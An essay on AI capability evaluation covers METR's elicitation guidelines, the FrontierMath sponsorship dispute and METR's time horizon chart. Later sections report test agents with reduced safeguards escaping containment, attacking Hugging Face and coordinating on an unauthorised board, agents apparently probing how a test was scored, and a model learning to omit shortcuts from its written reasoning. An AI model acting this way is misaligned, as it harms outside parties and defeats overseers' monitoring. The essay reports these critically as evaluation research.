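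Some traits are hard to classify as either abilities or dispositions. METR's *Resources* says its tasks aim to isolate core abilities and avoid depending heavily on a model's "disposition", but persistence seems to involve both. METR treats giving up with plenty of budget left as an easily fixed matter of disposition, but treats forgetting the goal as a real limit. A tester looking at one abandoned task might struggle to tell whether the model gave up or forgot the goal.

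### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test. METR gives three reasons for it in its example guidelines for testers. Someone might steal a model or otherwise get the chance to modify it. Even if nobody can modify it, users of a popular model will try so many prompts and tools that testers can't easily set an upper limit on what they might achieve. And a developer might have adjusted the model so that it fails the test but keeps most of its dangerous abilities.

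The guidelines use two sets of tasks, one for practice and one for the final test. Testers first make sure the model has had basic training in following instructions and using tools. They give it a command line, room to reason and a way to keep track of long tasks. Then they study its failures on the practice tasks and sort them by type.

| Type of failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
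| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions. | Fix it, even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success. |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. | Try to cure it on the practice tasks, but let any failures in the final test stand. |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. | Fix it in the final test too, or fix it only in practice and let later failures stand. |

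These categories play a role similar to that of normal function in medicine. Fixing a spurious failure lets a model use an ability it already has, while fixing a real one gives it a new ability. The baseline is the model's underlying ability, which testers can't observe directly and must infer from how easily a failure can be fixed. If a model succeeds only after a month of training, they can't be sure whether the training uncovered a skill or taught it. METR describes its recommendations as "reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote them. It warns that testers will overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious, and may underestimate it if they treat spurious failures as real.

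Evaluating AI models clearly resembles capabilities research. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) sorts ways of improving a finished model into five categories, including new tools, better prompts and scaffolding (programs that organise a model's reasoning and let it act as an agent). Testers use all of these and keep whatever raises the score. The main difference from product developers is that testers can then report the score and delete the improved agent.

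### How much do testers add?

METR (2024) measured how much of an agent's performance came from the developer's own training and how much from later elicitation. It used 195 tasks in 12 groups, including solving programming puzzles, repairing faulty servers, answering hard science questions and making rough numerical estimates. None of the tasks had been used to build the agents.

METR began with a simple agent program running GPT-4 as it was after pretraining, which completed 5 per cent of the tasks. With the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023, the same program completed 30 per cent. OpenAI's further training produced this gain, which was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

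For the June version, METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions, and used it to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. With these changes, the success rate rose from 30 to 38 per cent, but each figure has a margin of error of six points and the gain was not statistically significant.

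So in this case the developer's work mattered much more than the testers'. METR gives reasons to distrust the exact numbers. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so 5 per cent may be too low. It chose tasks whose difficulty suited GPT-4 agents, which may exaggerate the differences between them. But it could retrain GPT-4 only through a limited service that OpenAI offers customers, and a team with full access might have gained far more than eight points.

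Evaluation can cause capability spillover when other people reuse what testers invent. Hobbyists had something to gain from the code METR published for its simplest agent, which did noticeably better than two well-known open-source agents using the same model. Companies probably had little to learn, since METR assumes in its guidelines that laboratories already have much better agents than its own. Methods also pass from companies to testers, as METR's testers now choose from agent programs including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This kind of spillover looks small, though it could grow if outside testers got full access to the strongest models and published everything that worked.

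### FrontierMath

Developers can also use the test itself. Training a model on the answers raises its score without making it much better at anything else. Less obviously, developers can train ten models by ten different methods, run them all on the benchmark and keep the method that scores best. This adds more to capabilities than memorising answers, because a method that helps with unfamiliar mathematics may well help elsewhere. The comparison works only if the benchmark is hard enough to separate good models from very good ones, so developers keep needing new benchmarks as models improve.

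FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI also has the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch decided to withhold. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

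Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It had asked for permission to name OpenAI, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 the next month. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know these details. Epoch acknowledged that its agreement had never prevented it from telling them that an AI company was paying, and that it should have been more open.

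One contributor had guessed that OpenAI was the sponsor. They judged that the project had a worse balance of safety and capabilities than their other research, and drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it. They later decided that staying had been right, partly because they learned from it. Contributors who hadn't guessed could not consider OpenAI's sponsorship when deciding whether to stay.

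OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the problems. It had its own reason to keep the promise, since a memorised benchmark would no longer measure how good its models were. But OpenAI could keep the promise and still use the benchmark to compare training methods, which is what critics worried about. One reply was that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians and built a similar test with a little more time. If so, the benchmark contributed little to capabilities beyond what would have happened anyway, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how the company used it.

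In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25 per cent of Epoch's first set of problems, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems from Epoch.

OpenAI sponsored FrontierMath, but o3 would probably have improved at mathematics without the benchmark. Reasoning models, of which o3 was one of the first, also did much better at programming, which FrontierMath doesn't test. To show that the benchmark caused any of this rise, someone would need to compare developers who had access with similar ones who didn't, or find out which decisions OpenAI based on the scores.

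Keeping some of a benchmark's solutions secret can help detect cheating, but not the capability spillover that worried the critics. If a model does much better on problems whose answers its developer has than on equally hard problems whose answers are secret, the developer has probably trained on the answers. But if the benchmark helped the developer find a better way to train models, scores would rise on both sets.

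### The time horizon chart

Published results can also attract money. METR's best-known work is a chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model is likely to succeed half the time.

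METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One can write the curve as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *k* is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task, an 80 per cent chance for a two-hour task and a 20 per cent chance for a 32-hour task.

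The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model could do a day's work in every job.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every four months and that the update added much longer tasks. Models do worse when the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations,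 its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

The essay *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) argues that the chart probably does more harm than good, because it has probably brought more money into AI, while ordinary users already have a fair idea of what models can do. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, cited METR when they called the performance of agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on. An article in *The Atlantic* also used the chart as evidence that AI spending was not a bubble. The essay's author, who made one of METR's tasks, is now "less proud" of work on general capability tests.

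The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, said in 2000 that it had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve. The author thinks AI companies may treat the time horizon the same way. If they do, measuring the trend helps sustain it, even if no company trains on METR's tasks.

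One reply is that AI was already improving at roughly this rate before METR first published the chart in March 2025. The data then showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). Progress has since sped up. Over 20 months, a horizon grows about sevenfold if it doubles every seven months and 32-fold if it doubles every four. But Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024, which was also before the chart was published.

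This is good evidence that the chart started neither the trend nor the acceleration. It doesn't rule out a later effect, because money raised in 2025 may take a year or more to turn into data centres and better models, but there is little evidence of one. Sequoia's partners cited the chart, but they might have invested just as much without it, because they had seen how quickly AI companies' sales were growing.

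The author's best counter-argument is that governments need the information, because without independent measurements officials would depend on figures from companies that have products to sell. The author grants that evidence like the chart seems to reach governments, but is unsure whether they draw good conclusions from it. METR could brief officials privately instead of publishing, but the public would then know even less, and the author already complains that the public gets too little from the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal, and some of those people presumably went on to worry about AI.

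The chart may also mislead the investors it attracts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are much tidier than real work, but a pitch to investors can easily include the chart and omit the warning.

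*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* still sees value in some evaluation. It praises METR's tests of monitorability, which is how easily people can tell from a model's behaviour or reasoning that it is misbehaving. Developers who try to do well on such a test can make their models easier to supervise. The danger is that they will improve the results without making supervision easier, as when Google's accidental penalty taught a model to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning.

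### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, a capability test did direct harm when agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) explains that it used models that were less inclined to refuse, and left out the filters that normally stop them from pursuing dangerous activity, to estimate their maximum ability.

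METR investigated and published its findings in August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI first said the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored.

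OpenAI had a good reason to reduce refusals. METR's guidelines count an ethical refusal as a spurious failure, since someone who stole the model could remove it with a little training. But refusals also help make a released model safe, so removing them for a test temporarily creates a more dangerous system than any customer will use. The test environment has to contain that system, and in this case it did not.

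OpenAI was testing whether the agents could break into computers, and it also learned that they would do so outside the limits it had set. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The information may prove valuable, but Hugging Face never agreed to help provide it. OpenAI says its models also reached the public internet in separate incidents, during tests that two outside partners were running with reduced safeguards.

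The evaluation aimed to find out about a danger, so most people would call it safety research. That label describes the purpose of the work, which can still be dangerous to carry out, as research on smallpox vaccines can be. A regulator that exempted safety research from its containment rules would have exempted this test, and Europe's exemption for research before release raises a similar worry.

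### Treadmills and screening programmes

Doctors also look for danger in people who seem well, and sometimes they have to provoke it. Narrowed arteries may cause no trouble at rest, so in an exercise stress test, a patient walks on an increasingly steep treadmill while a machine records the heart's electrical activity. Very occasionally, the exertion causes a heart attack. People don't call the test an enhancement, even though it makes the patient's heart work much harder than usual.

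Elicitation resembles a treadmill stress test as long as testers only reveal what a model can already do. But the patient's extra effort ends with the test, whereas anyone who learns of a prompt or training method that brought out a model's best performance can copy it. The patient also accepts a small risk for the sake of a diagnosis, but a model that escapes during testing can harm people who had no part in the test.

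A capability test is more useful if someone has decided beforehand what a bad result will lead to. For example, a company might commit to holding back any model that reaches a given score on a hacking test. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* complains that the time horizon chart measures a problem ever more precisely without changing its course. Health authorities consider much the same issue before they screen a whole population for a disease. They usually ask whether an effective treatment exists, because finding an incurable illness a year earlier may give the patient only an extra year of knowing about it. They also consider false alarms, which can lead to needless operations. In the company's case, a false alarm would delay the model's release.

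### Four verdicts on a test

If tests are classified by their makers' aims, METR's are safety research, because METR's stated mission is to assess catastrophic risks. Epoch says its mission is to help people understand and measure AI, which is closer to what Kokotajlo calls basic science. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and may have wanted it for several reasons. A mathematician who wrote problems for it might have had another aim, and could not have known whose purposes the work would serve without knowing who was paying for it.

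Comparing a model's performance before and after evaluation work clearly shows what elicitation adds, such as the eight points in METR's study, but shows little of what other evaluation work contributes to capabilities. The comparison shows no effect when someone simply runs a test, and it would miss the test's influence on a developer who used it to choose a training method or an investor who read the results.

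People who think that safety and capabilities are inseparable can point out that testers can't find a model's limits without pushing it towards them. This is the dependency claim again, and it is quite strong for capability tests but much weaker for tendency tests. Gray Swan can measure how often an agent cheats without making it any better at its work.

A rough line works better here if funders base it on the arrangements for a test rather than on its subject. They can ask who owns the questions, who can run the test and how often, what will happen to the elicited model, and who will see the results first. A private mathematics benchmark that Epoch ran once on each released model would give developers little help in training their next model, but the same problems could help a great deal if a developer had the solutions and could use them every day.
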